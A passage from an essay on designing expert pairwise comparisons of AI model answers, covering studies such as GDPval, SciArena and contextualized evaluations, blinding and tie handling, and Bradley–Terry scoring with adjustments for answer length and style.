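The samples largely fixed the formatting problems, and the statutes halved the complaints about statutes. Neither did much to reduce complaints that answers didn't connect the law to the facts of the case. An engineering answer can fail in the same way if it quotes the right page of the database manual but doesn't explain what that page means for a large table that customers are using.

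These comments explain low marks more than they explain choices between good answers. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, and the models (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus) are well behind current ones. Each subject had only one marker, so one person's habits could account for much of a pattern.

In the second study, leaving something out was sometimes the better decision. *LawFlow* (Das, Le and colleagues, 2025) looked at operating agreements, which set out how the owners of a small company will run it. Law students drafted the agreements, a language model acting as judge criticised them, and a law professor and the student who wrote each draft responded to the criticisms.

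One of the model judge's objections was that an agreement did not cover the details of the company's operations. The professor and the student both defended the omission, saying that such details belong in leases and other separate documents. The student also argued that including them would make the agreement less flexible and create more room for conflict. Another of the model judge's objections was that requiring unanimous decisions could lead to deadlock. The professor thought this was much less of a problem in a company with two members, but that the suggested procedure for settling disputes was worth considering.

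However, the professor agreed with the model judge that one omission was a real problem. A clause gave members the first chance to buy a departing member's share but did not say how to value the share. The professor also compared two of the students' agreements with model-drafted versions and preferred the model's version of one, partly because it was more complete.

The responses show a difference between completing every item on a list and including what a particular client needs, though one professor with limited practical experience can't speak for the whole profession.

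### When the reason is not the cause

People can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. In a well-known demonstration, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choices by differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

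Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether the same thing can happen when people compare model answers. Fifty online annotators each read 20 pairs of answers and picked the better answer in each pair. After some pairs, a second page showed the annotator's choice and asked for a justification. Four times per annotator, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the annotator didn't object and wrote a justification anyway.

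One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". An annotator chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The second page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu's annotators were not experts, and the answers were no longer than 500 characters. An engineer who has spent twenty minutes comparing two designs might notice a swap far more often, but the experiment didn't test this. Some annotators who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had not entirely forgotten it. The result shows that a confident, detailed explanation can be wrong about the choice it explains, but not that most explanations are.

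Experts may find depth an especially easy reason to cite after they have chosen. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), a study of methods for software engineering research, evaluators compared labels that people and a model had given to interview passages, without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's labels 58 times out of 95 and praised their analytical depth. But they also praised the depth of the human labels, so depth alone can't explain the preference. The study suggests that the model's labels may have won because they were readable and polished.

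Another approach is to ignore what people say and work out which qualities predict their choices. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, took a sample of about 5,000 comparisons and used automatic tools to score each answer on nine qualities. They then fitted a formula that predicts the winner from the differences between the two answers' scores. Leaving out any constant term, it has this form:

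Chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>9</sub>*d*<sub>9</sub>

Each *d* is A's lead over B on one quality, and each *w* is that quality's weight. Coherence (how logically the parts of the answer fit together) had the largest weight at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41, while factuality's was only 0.05. If the two answers were otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in coherence would give A a 64% chance of winning, compared with 60% for completeness and 51% for factuality.

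Experts may still care about truth even though factuality got a low weight. About 70% of the sample came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where many voters can't check what they read, and automatic factuality scores contain errors. The weights also affect one another. Relevance got a weight of −0.31, which taken literally would mean that people prefer less relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suspect that long, overly detailed answers scored well on relevance but lost the vote. The formula predicted about 68% of the choices in a separate test set, so it misses much of what decides a vote.

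Even so, the results fit the reasons Xu and colleagues' experts gave. In both studies, clarity or coherence mattered most, and completeness also counted. This agreement makes it less likely that experts cite completeness only to justify choices they made for other reasons, although most voters in the larger study were not experts.

### Completeness is not foresight

Experts' preference for complete answers doesn't show that they prefer answers that anticipate problems. Xu and colleagues counted an answer as complete if it covered every aspect of the question or gave all the information needed to clarify it. The second cause of baldness clearly counts towards completeness because the question was about causes, but a warning about a failed index build may not, because the developer didn't ask about failures.

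Neither Xu and colleagues' nine aspects nor Jahan and colleagues' nine qualities include a category for warnings about problems the asker did not mention. If an expert preferred an answer because it gave such a warning, the coders would have had to file that reason under completeness, specificity or something else. We can learn even less about foresight from the NASA study, because most of its questions were about what a finished paper contained, and an answer about a past experiment seldom needs to warn the reader about problems ahead.

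Some of the NASA comments point the other way. Eight experts complained, unprompted, about irrelevant or unnecessary material. One had asked for a paper's main technical proposition and also received its justification and impact. "I didn't ask for that," the expert said. An edge case that matters to the reader isn't padding, but the expert has to recognise that it matters, and a grader in a hurry may notice only that the answer is longer.

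None of these studies varied only the number of edge cases an answer covered. The claim that foresight itself leads experts to prefer an answer is therefore an inference from what experts say about completeness and from the arguments about cost and silence.

A direct test would need three versions of one correct answer. The first would give only the direct reply, the second would add a relevant edge case, and the third would add an equally long passage that was true but useless to the asker. If experts preferred the second version to both others, length could not explain the result. The experimenters should also collect all the votes before asking for reasons, because a form that mentions edge cases would prompt the experts to look for them.

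## Choosing questions and experts and running the comparison

Evaluators learn little from an expert's preference for the fuller answer if the expert had to guess what the asker was doing, recognised which model wrote one of the answers, or ran out of time to check them. Evaluators have to deal with most of these problems before the experts vote.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, is a good example because Patwardhan and colleagues describe most of the procedure in detail. They first released their paper in October 2025 and published a fuller version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including software developers, mechanical engineers and industrial engineers. OpenAI released 220 of them publicly, five per occupation. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a professional's finished work, which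 graders compare with a model's attempt. The released tasks took professionals nearly seven hours on average, so they are much bigger than a question about a database, but comparing two database answers involves the same decisions.

### Collecting the questions

Evaluators can use questions that people have already asked, have experts write questions based on past work, or invent them. Real questions, like those on SciArena, have the missing details and odd wording that models must handle in practice. But evaluators rarely know who asked them or why, popular topics recur, and a company's own questions may contain confidential details.

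GDPval's tasks came from experts' past work, so the writers knew what the situation had required. Each writer first completed a practice task and got feedback. Reviewers then checked every real task at least three times, and five times on average. One reviewer had to come from the same occupation and confirm that a colleague could do the job with the information provided. Experts rated the released tasks 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation. One industrial engineer liked the redesign tasks because they came with measured drawings and involved practical concerns such as visibility and walking distances.

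Reviewing also makes the requests clearer. Graders considered 89% of the released tasks well specified and only 8% underspecified, while real clients often leave out something important. In one case from *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work by the data company Surge AI, a client called Anna had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale was long delayed. If a reviewer had added "and tell me about any deadlines" to the request, nearly every competent answer would have covered the point, and nobody could have seen which systems would mention it unprompted.

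Inventing questions takes the least work, and it lets evaluators include failures too rare to turn up in a small sample. But a writer who starts from an edge case tends to hint at it. If both answers deal with the edge case in nearly every pair, the question is probably giving it away. Evaluators should also choose the questions before they see any answers, because otherwise they can easily keep the ones on which a favourite model does well.

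The number of questions matters more than the number of votes on each. GDPval collected nine comparisons per model on each task, or 45 per occupation, but those 45 cover only five tasks. One odd task therefore accounts for a fifth of the result for an occupation such as mechanical engineers. Releasing tasks openly lets other researchers repeat the test, but developers can then tune later models to it, even without meaning to.

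### Stating the asker's situation

Suppose Answer A in the PostgreSQL example builds the index with the ordinary command and Answer B uses CONCURRENTLY. B is better for a shop that is taking orders because it doesn't block them, while A is better for a copy of the database that nobody else is using because it is simpler and finishes sooner. If the question doesn't include this detail, each grader has to imagine a situation. If 60% of them picture the live shop, B wins 60% of the votes. That win rate measures what the graders imagined, since they would all have agreed if they had known the facts.

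Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested how much this matters. They took 3,580 questions from five collections used to test language models. GPT-4o labelled 76% of them as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information (a question could have several labels). Three models agreed that 1,881 of the questions needed more context. For these, the models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might be "Do you have high blood pressure?", with the answer "yes". Each original question ended up with about nine such follow-ups. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

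The main experiment compared three pairs of models under three conditions:

- Neither the models nor the graders had the context.
- Only the graders had it, so they judged ordinary answers against a particular person's needs.
- Both had it, so the models could tailor their answers.

Three people judged each of 100 examples for every pair of models in every condition, for a total of 2,700 ratings. The raters were not experts and came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. Each rater saw the answers in random order, could declare a tie, and had to explain their choice.

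| Pair of models | No context | Context for graders only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% to 49% | 41% to 51% | 53% to 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B | 59% to 38% | 46% to 36% | 56% to 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B against Jamba 1.5 Large | 39% to 54% | 37% to 50% | 49% to 34% |

(The rest are ties. The figures leave out examples on which the three graders reached no majority.)

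Context reversed people's overall preference in two of the three pairs, but only when both the models and the graders had it. The models wrote new answers using the context, so the reversals show that one model used it better, not that people changed their minds about the same two answers. When only the graders had the context, people's overall favourite stayed the same in all three pairs, though Claude's lead shrank. Giving model judges the context, however, was enough to change their overall favourite in every pair, although one pair had been nearly tied without it.

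The reversals call for some caution because the samples are small. Without context, GPT-4o won 33 comparisons (40%) and Gemini won 40 (49%), a gap that could easily be chance. With context for both, GPT-4o won 48 to 30. The shift towards GPT-4o is therefore better established than Gemini's original lead.

Malaviya and colleagues also found that with context, explanations based on surface features, such as style, became 5 to 7 percentage points less common among people and model judges. Agreement between people rose by about 3 to 9 points, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. The effect would probably be larger for engineers, who know how much depends on whether a system is live, but the study didn't test them.

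GDPval put the full context in the request. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

The second of Malaviya and colleagues' conditions is probably the most useful for studying foresight. The models see the question as the asker wrote it, and the graders also see a description of the asker's situation. An answer can then earn credit for covering a danger the asker didn't mention. It can also lose unfairly for omitting something that couldn't have been guessed, so the description should include only facts that a competent adviser would have asked about or allowed for. For example, it could fairly include "The shop takes orders day and night", because an answer can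 allow for this even if the question doesn't mention it, by giving one command for live tables and another for idle ones.

If two graders cast opposite votes and their explanations describe different askers, the situation needs more detail. Evaluators can add it and run the question again with new graders.

### Matching experts to topics

The easiest way to match graders to questions is by occupation, as GDPval did. Its experts needed the required years of experience and had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Prospective graders also completed a questionnaire about their occupation. About one applicant in ten was accepted. OpenAI paid at least $40 an hour, and none of the paper's authors graded any work.

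Matching experts to questions by job title can still be too broad. A software developer who has built websites for fourteen years may never have recovered a damaged database. Matching by topic avoids this, but narrow specialists are scarce and expensive, and the people who know a product best may have worked for its maker. Graders with closer expertise may also agree more or less often.

It is cheaper to recruit by occupation and ask graders to mark the topics they have worked on. Graders also need a way to decline pairs they can't judge, because otherwise they will vote anyway. Even SciArena's team couldn't judge some of the votes it reviewed. If nobody declines a pair across hundreds of varied questions, graders may believe that admitting ignorance will lose them pay or standing. If they mention only layout and tone when explaining their votes on questions about pressure vessels or encryption,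 that also suggests they are voting on pairs they can't judge.

### Hiding the source and evening out the format

Graders who know the source of an answer can be influenced by a model's reputation or by wariness of AI work, as the code reviewers were. GDPval's graders therefore saw the work without labels, and OpenAI removed the models' names from the filenames.

The blinding was imperfect because the work contained clues to who had produced it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. They left these clues in because they didn't want to alter the style or content of the work. Graders may have been able to infer which model had produced one piece, and therefore that a person had produced the other.

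Deleting a model's name from its answer is safe, but rewriting the answer to disguise its style may weaken a warning or change one character in a command. SciArena used a model to standardize the formatting, which is quick, but evaluators who do this should check that all commands, numbers and units are unchanged.

Evaluators can ask graders to guess which source wrote which answer, but they have to wait until after the vote, since asking earlier would set graders looking for clues. With two possible sources and 100 independent guesses, graders who can't tell the sources apart will get about 50 right and seldom more than 60. If graders get 70 right, the disguise failed, or perhaps one source was so much better that they identified it by its quality.

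Format can sway graders even when the source is well hidden. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1's win rate in GDPval was 14% for plain text but 45% to 48% for PDF, Excel and PowerPoint files. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the plain-text tasks also tended to differ in kind and occupation, so format can't explain the whole gap. They also told GPT-5 to turn its pages into images and inspect them, avoid unusual characters and cut unnecessary words. The stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also told GPT-5 to check that it had delivered everything requested, so some of the gain may have come from the content.

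When experts compare two written answers to a technical question, it usually makes sense to show both in the same font, heading style and code formatting. A table that helps the reader choose between two commands is content and should stay. If the task is to produce a slide deck, appearance should count because it is part of the job.

### Order, ties and repeated votes

Some graders tend to prefer the answer on the left, or the one they read first. Randomising the order keeps this from favouring one model in the long run, but in a small study one model may still appear on the left more often. Putting each model on the left exactly half of the time avoids this and takes little extra work. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Joules-to-GDP*, which reused GDPval's 220 tasks to measure how much value models produce for the energy they consume.

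Evaluators can easily check whether graders favor one side by calculating how often each side wins. On SciArena, answer A won 49.2% of the votes that named a winner, less than one percentage point from an even split. Individual graders could still nearly always choose the same side, so evaluators should also calculate the share for each person.

The order of the questions also matters, because tired graders read less carefully. If everyone gets the questions in the same order, graders are always tired when they reach the last ones. Shuffling the questions for each grader spreads the effect of tiredness across the whole set. GDPval's experts decided how many tasks to do in a session, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that "items were not randomized", which seems to refer to the order of the tasks.

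Whether to allow ties depends partly on what the evaluators want to know. Forcing graders to choose can reveal small differences they would otherwise dismiss, but it also leads them to invent some. GDPval's graders could rate the model's work as better than, as good as, or worse than the human's. In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, ties among human graders rose from 4–11% without context to 14–20% when both models and graders had it, an increase that a forced choice would have hidden. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people form weaker preferences when both answers meet the user's needs well enough.

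Graders should have separate options for "equally good" and "I can't tell", because only the first is a judgment about the answers. If one grader declares five times as many ties as colleagues working on the same questions, evaluators should ask what that grader counts as a tie. They should also decide how to count ties before they see the votes, since the choice affects both the win rate and how much graders seem to agree.

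Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a single answer may be unusually good or bad. GDPval took three samples of each model's work on every task and had three experts grade each sample. If the experts disagree about the same sample, the grading is uncertain, but if they agree about each sample and the model wins with one and loses with the next, the model is inconsistent. Someone with a small budget would usually learn more from new questions than from more samples or grades on the same ones, since anything unusual about a task affects all nine of its grades.

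Nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks make 1,980 per model. If each takes an hour, that is about a year of full-time work for one person and costs nearly $80,000 at GDPval's lowest rate of pay.

### Time and tools for checking

GDPval's comparisons took over an hour on average. Experts took 109 minutes the first time they graded a particular task, a little over a quarter of the time a professional needed to do the work. Comparing two answers to a single question takes less time. In Xu and colleagues' study, it took 15 to 30 minutes.

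A fixed time limit keeps costs predictable and treats every pair of answers alike, but if it is too short, graders can only judge surface features, which favors answers that sound confident. Letting graders decide how long to spend suits questions of uneven difficulty, though some will rush if they are paid per vote. OpenAI's staff monitored the average time people took, and reviewers flagged work that looked careless. Reading speed provides a similar check. At 240 words a minute, two 600-word answers take five minutes to read, so a grader who votes after two minutes hasn't read both in full.

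Giving graders more time helps little unless they can also check the answers. For the PostgreSQL question, they need a test database. An expert who only reads an answer might overlook that it puts the CONCURRENTLY command inside a transaction, but one who runs it will see an error message within seconds. A mechanical engineer might need the relevant standard and a calculator. Graders should record what they checked, because testing only one of the two answers can make it look worse by exposing its faults and not the other's. If graders ask a chatbot for help, its preferences may affect the results, so evaluators should either forbid this or have graders report it.

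Some answers, such as advice on preventing corrosion over ten years, can't be tested in an hour. "Couldn't check" is the honest mark for these. If graders use it for a third of the questions, they need more time or better tools, or the questions don't suit this kind of grading.

### Reasons and harmful errors

Evaluators can ask graders to give reasons in their own words or to tick them on a list. Ticked reasons are easier to count, and a list reminds graders of faults they might forget, as happened with the NASA experts and invented citations. But a list also suggests reasons that graders didn't have. Free text can reveal unexpected reasons, but someone has to sort them.

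Patwardhan and colleagues read the detailed justifications that GDPval's graders wrote, identified three broad groups of faults, and had a language model sort the justifications into these groups and into narrower types. The figures below add up the narrower types and give the totals as shares of all the work each model submitted.

| Fault named by graders | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
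|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| of which: required content missing | 3.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Formatting faults | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Graders blamed factual errors much less often than missing or unsuitable material. This fits the idea that correctness seldom decides between two competent pieces of work, but the figures can't establish it. In the 2025 version, graders could give each piece of work only one label, so they may have recorded a more obvious fault instead of an error. The figures also exclude errors that graders didn't notice.

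The faults in the table also explain few of the losses. Claude lost 52% of its comparisons, but the faults add up to only about 15% of its work. The 2025 version left the label blank when a grader's reasoning was unclear, and many experts may have just found the human's work somewhat better. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", so differences in depth may be common among the unlabelled losses. A list of faults is poorly suited to showing such differences, and this one has no category for foresight, since "required content" means something that the task asked for.

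The two versions of the paper summarise the reasons for losses differently. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting and had the fewest problems with instructions. In the 2026 figures, GPT-5 lost more often because of problems with instructions than because of formatting, and Claude had slightly fewer problems with instructions than GPT-5. Evaluators who sort reasons automatically should keep the original wording, have a person sort a sample independently, and avoid drawing strong conclusions from a gap of one or two points.

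A vote for the better answer doesn't show whether either answer contains a dangerous mistake, so graders need a separate way to report one. GDPval's follow-up ratings have a useful definition: work was "catastrophic" if using it would be harmful or dangerously wrong, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis, recommended fraud or suggested something that would cause physical injury. But the follow-up covered only work that had lost, so it would not have recorded a dangerous error in winning work. Such an error is more worrying because people are more likely to use the winning work.

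Graders should be able to flag either answer for a harmful error, and should quote the sentence that worries them so that a second expert can check it. If graders flag only the losing answer, they may be using flags to justify their votes. In a small study, an absence of flags is only weak evidence that harmful errors are rare. If one answer in a hundred contains a harmful error, a sample of 100 answers still has a 37% chance of containing none.

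### GDPval scores since 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 led in the original paper with 47.6% (wins and ties), but scores have since risen. When Patwardhan and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2026, their updated results had several models above 50% and the best at about 74%. The results table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, published in April 2026, lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, GPT-5.4 at 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%, again counting wins and ties. The table doesn't name the graders, so these figures may not be strictly comparable with those from 2025.

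Scores this high are less useful for choosing between models. With 220 tasks, the 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance, and both usually match or beat the human's work. Patwardhan and colleagues had expected this and suggested replacing the human work with work from increasingly strong models.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed scores from GDPval-AA v2, a version of GDPval run by the company Artificial Analysis that compares models with one another on the same kind of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 1,748 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about 1,760. A score of roughly 1,000 corresponds to the human experts' work, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, which also says that a panel of three language models judges the results. The scores are more recent than the percentages, but because language models do the judging, they don't measure what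 experts prefer.

The choice of opponent can change a result as much as the choice of model. Zeinali and colleagues compared the open model GLM 5.2 with work by experts alone and work by experts who had used AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as the unassisted work. The judge was again a language model, which agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked. Someone deciding between two models usually learns most from a comparison with the model they already use.

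### A short grading form

The form below asks about each answer separately before the overall vote. When Malaviya and colleagues' graders had context, they worked in a similar order, checking whether each answer met each of the asker's needs before choosing between the answers. They agreed more often when one answer met more of those needs than the other. The asker's situation should appear at the top of the form, and graders should fill in the first four rows for both answers.

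| What the grader records | Options |
|---|---|
| Correctness: did you find a false statement or a command that fails? | None found / minor / serious / couldn't check |
| Foresight: does the answer deal with likely problems that the asker didn't mention? | Yes / partly / no / nothing needed |
| Usefulness: could this asker act on the answer as written? | Yes / after small additions / no |
| Harm: could following the answer cause injury, data loss, serious financial loss or a breach of the law? | No / yes (quote the sentence) |
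| Overall: which answer would you give this asker? | A / B / equally good / can't judge |
| Reason: what decided your vote? | One or two sentences |

For the two payment answers described earlier, an expert might find no false statements in either, mark A "no" and B "yes" for foresight, and then vote for B. Another might give the same marks but vote for A because the asker is only building a prototype. Their votes alone would show only that they disagreed, but the form also shows that they saw the same strengths and valued them differently. The "nothing needed" option keeps a short answer from losing marks when there was nothing useful to add. There is no "both bad" button because the usefulness row already records whether each answer is good enough.

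One weakness of the form is that it tells graders, just before they vote, that foresight matters. Someone who would have chosen the shorter answer may reconsider after marking it "no". To find out what experts prefer without prompting, evaluators can ask half of the graders only for an overall vote and a reason, then compare the two groups. If the fuller answer wins much more often with the form, the form is creating part of the preference. A grader who has already decided on B may also mark it higher on everything, so rows that nearly always favour the same answer are suspect.

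Separate marks also take time. The first three rows require six marks, which I roughly estimate would add six minutes to a comparison, at half a minute per mark plus three minutes to note the evidence. That is less than 6% more time for a GDPval task that already takes 109 minutes, but 30% more for a technical question that takes 20. At 20 minutes per question, evaluators with 200 hours could then complete about 460 comparisons instead of 600. Those who can't spare the time could use the full form on a random third of the pairs, which would add an average of two minutes per comparison and allow about 545.

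## Turning votes into scores, and separating depth from length and style

The experts' votes give evaluators a list of wins, losses and ties. A plain win rate summarises these results well if every system faced the same opponents on the same questions, but that seldom happens with more than two systems. A system can win 60% of its comparisons because it is good or because it met weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the strength of the opponents. Evaluators can also extend it to estimate how much of a system's success is associated with long answers or heavy formatting. This is much harder, because an answer that explains more is usually longer too.

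### From odds to strength scores

The model starts from odds, the number of wins for every loss. Give each system a strength *s*, which is a positive number, and suppose that the odds of A beating B are the ratio of their strengths:

P(A wins) / P(B wins) = *s*<sub>A</sub> / *s*<sub>B</sub>

This rule can predict the result between two systems that were never compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at odds of 3/2 × 2/1, or 3 to 1, which is 75% of the time.

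Sums are easier to handle than products, so statisticians work with the natural logarithm of each strength, β = ln *s*. The log-odds of A beating B are then β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>, and since the two chances add up to 1:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

A computer searches for the set of scores that would have made the recorded votes most likely. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), Thurstone proposed a model of the same form in 1927, using the bell-shaped normal curve instead of the formula above. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published theirs in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had arrived at it independently in 1929.

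Cattelan illustrates the method with 303 business students in Vienna who compared six universities, two at a time, as places to study abroad. London beat Paris by 186 votes to 91, with 26 students undecided. If each undecided student counts as half a vote for each side, London's share is 66%. Thurstone's model, fitted to all fifteen pairings at once, also gives 66%. SciArena also counts a tie as half a vote for each system. Cattelan prefers to add a threshold to the model, so that voters declare a tie when the difference they perceive is too small. How often voters tie then helps to estimate how large a difference they notice.

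Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. Evaluators therefore can't put two studies on one scale unless at least one system appears in both. Those who test new models each year need to keep an old one in the pool to compare results across years.

The scoring model also gives each system a single strength across all subjects. On SciArena, OpenAI's o3 scored 1,151 overall, but 1,177 in engineering and 1,118 in the humanities and social sciences. For an engineering team, the engineering score is more useful than the overall one if it is based on enough votes.

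### What 60 wins in 100 can show

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, with no ties. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is 0.405. Leaderboards usually convert this to the Elo scale from chess, where 400 points represent odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 174 points, and A's lead is 0.405 × 174, or about 70 points.

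How far could luck have produced that lead? A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed win rate, *n* the number of votes and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 60 wins in 100, this comes to (0.619 ± 0.098) ÷ 1.038, or roughly 50% to 69%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 1 to 139 points. With four times as many votes and the same win rate (240 wins in 400), the interval would be about half as wide, from 55% to 65%.

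An evaluator can reverse the calculation to find how many votes a test needs. The table gives the approximate number of independent votes needed for an 80% chance of detecting that A is really ahead, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| True win rate of A | Lead in Elo points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 50 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |

Small gaps on a leaderboard therefore mean very little. In SciArena's January 2026 ranking, Claude 4.1 Opus was second with 1,126 points and GPT-5 was third with 1,123. If those scores were exactly right, Claude would win about 50.6% of direct comparisons with GPT-5, and confirming its lead would take about 60,000 such comparisons. Claude had taken part in 341 comparisons across all opponents.

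### When 100 votes count as 50

The arithmetic so far treats votes as independent, but votes from the same expert are not. If an engineer hates bullet points and one system uses them constantly, thirty votes from that engineer may amount to a single opinion. Votes on the same question, such as GDPval's nine grades per task, are also linked, because anything unusual about the question affects them all.

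Survey statisticians correct for such links. If votes come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between votes in the same group, then *n* votes carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ten experts cast ten votes each and ρ is a modest 0.1, the 100 votes carry as much information as about 53 independent ones. The interval around 60% then runs from 47% to 72%, so A's lead is no longer distinguishable from a tie. If each expert's ten votes were always identical, the 100 votes would carry only as much information as ten independent ones.

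Evaluators can also avoid estimating ρ by resampling the experts. They draw a new sample of experts at random, allowing repeats, keep all the votes of each expert drawn, and refit the model. They do this hundreds of times to see how much the scores change, then do the same with questions. Resampling individual votes instead would separate votes that share an expert or a question, and make the scores look steadier than they are.

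### Lessons from marking schoolwork

Education researchers have used pairwise comparison for years, under the name of comparative judgement. Teachers compare students' essays or mathematics scripts two at a time, and the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into marks. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of such comparisons, about three quarters of them from education. They measured how far the resulting scores reflected real differences between the items and not noise:

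Reliability = (*SD*² − *MSE*) / *SD*²

Here *SD* is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures their spread, and *MSE* is the average squared standard error of a score. A reliability of 1 would mean the scores had no noise.

Kinnear and colleagues concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Each comparison involves two items, so twenty essays would need 100 comparisons. Earlier advice was stricter, at 10 to 14 comparisons per item for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for a reliability of 0.80, because above that level, when they split the judges at random into two groups, the groups' scores usually agreed.

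Two of their warnings apply directly to language models. First, some studies save effort by using earlier votes to choose the next pair, for example by matching items that seem close. This inflates the reliability figure, so a leaderboard that chooses pairs this way may look more certain than it is. Second, more votes don't help much if people want different things. In three studies where consumers tasted coffee, ice cream and pizza, reliability stayed below 0.80 even with more than 100 comparisons per item.

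The rule of ten probably doesn't carry over to language models, because their scores are much closer together than those of schoolchildren's work. The standard deviation of scores in comparative judgement is typically between 1.5 and 3.5 units of log-odds. For the 38 models in SciArena's ranking, it is about 74 Elo points, or 0.43 units. When systems are closely matched, the squared error of a score after *n* comparisons is roughly 4/*n*. Ten comparisons per model would therefore give a reliability of 0.43² ÷ (0.43² + 4/10), or about 0.3. Reaching 0.80 would take around 90 comparisons per model, spread over many questions, and more if the votes came in groups. Even then, only the general order of the models would be reliable, not the gaps between neighbours.

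### Adding length and style to the model

To see how much length matters, evaluators add a term to the log-odds:

log-odds that A wins = β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ*z*

In this formula, *z* measures how much longer A's answer is, and γ, the length coefficient, measures how strongly votes depend on that difference. If γ is zero, length doesn't help predict votes once we know which systems wrote the answers. If γ is positive, longer answers tend to win, and the β scores estimate how the systems would compare at equal length. The formula can also include terms for formatting.

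LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this adjustment to Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time. It defined the length difference as (length<sub>A</sub> − length<sub>B</sub>) ÷ (length<sub>A</sub> + length<sub>B</sub>), so twenty extra words count for much more between two very short answers than between two long ones. The length coefficient was 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold type were all about 0.03 or less.

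Adjusting for style changed the ranking considerably. The small model GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These models are long out of date, but the shifts show how much a ranking can depend on this adjustment.

When LMSYS adjusted only for formatting, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. When it also adjusted for length, the coefficient fell to 0.031. Much of the apparent preference for lists therefore seems to have been a preference for the longer answers that contain them. The length coefficient could absorb a preference for depth in the same way.

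### What SciArena's voters rewarded

SciArena applied the same method to 20,832 votes by researchers, covering 47 models. A third of the questions ask for an explanation of a concept, a quarter ask about the state of the art, and just under a quarter ask about challenges and limitations. Only 9% ask about methods, the type closest to an engineer's "how do I do this?" The 102 researchers in the first round were all graduate or doctoral students, and 42 of them worked in engineering. They knew their fields but probably had less experience than GDPval's graders with what goes wrong on the job.

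Zhao and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.141, against 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena, and concluded that SciArena's voters were less biased towards length. That may be right, but a coefficient means nothing without the unit of *z*. They report no unit and say that they followed earlier work on the Arena sites. There are two obvious readings:

- If *z* is the raw ratio that LMSYS defined, an answer twice as long as its rival has a *z* of one third. Between equally strong systems, 0.141 then gives the longer answer a 51.2% chance of winning.
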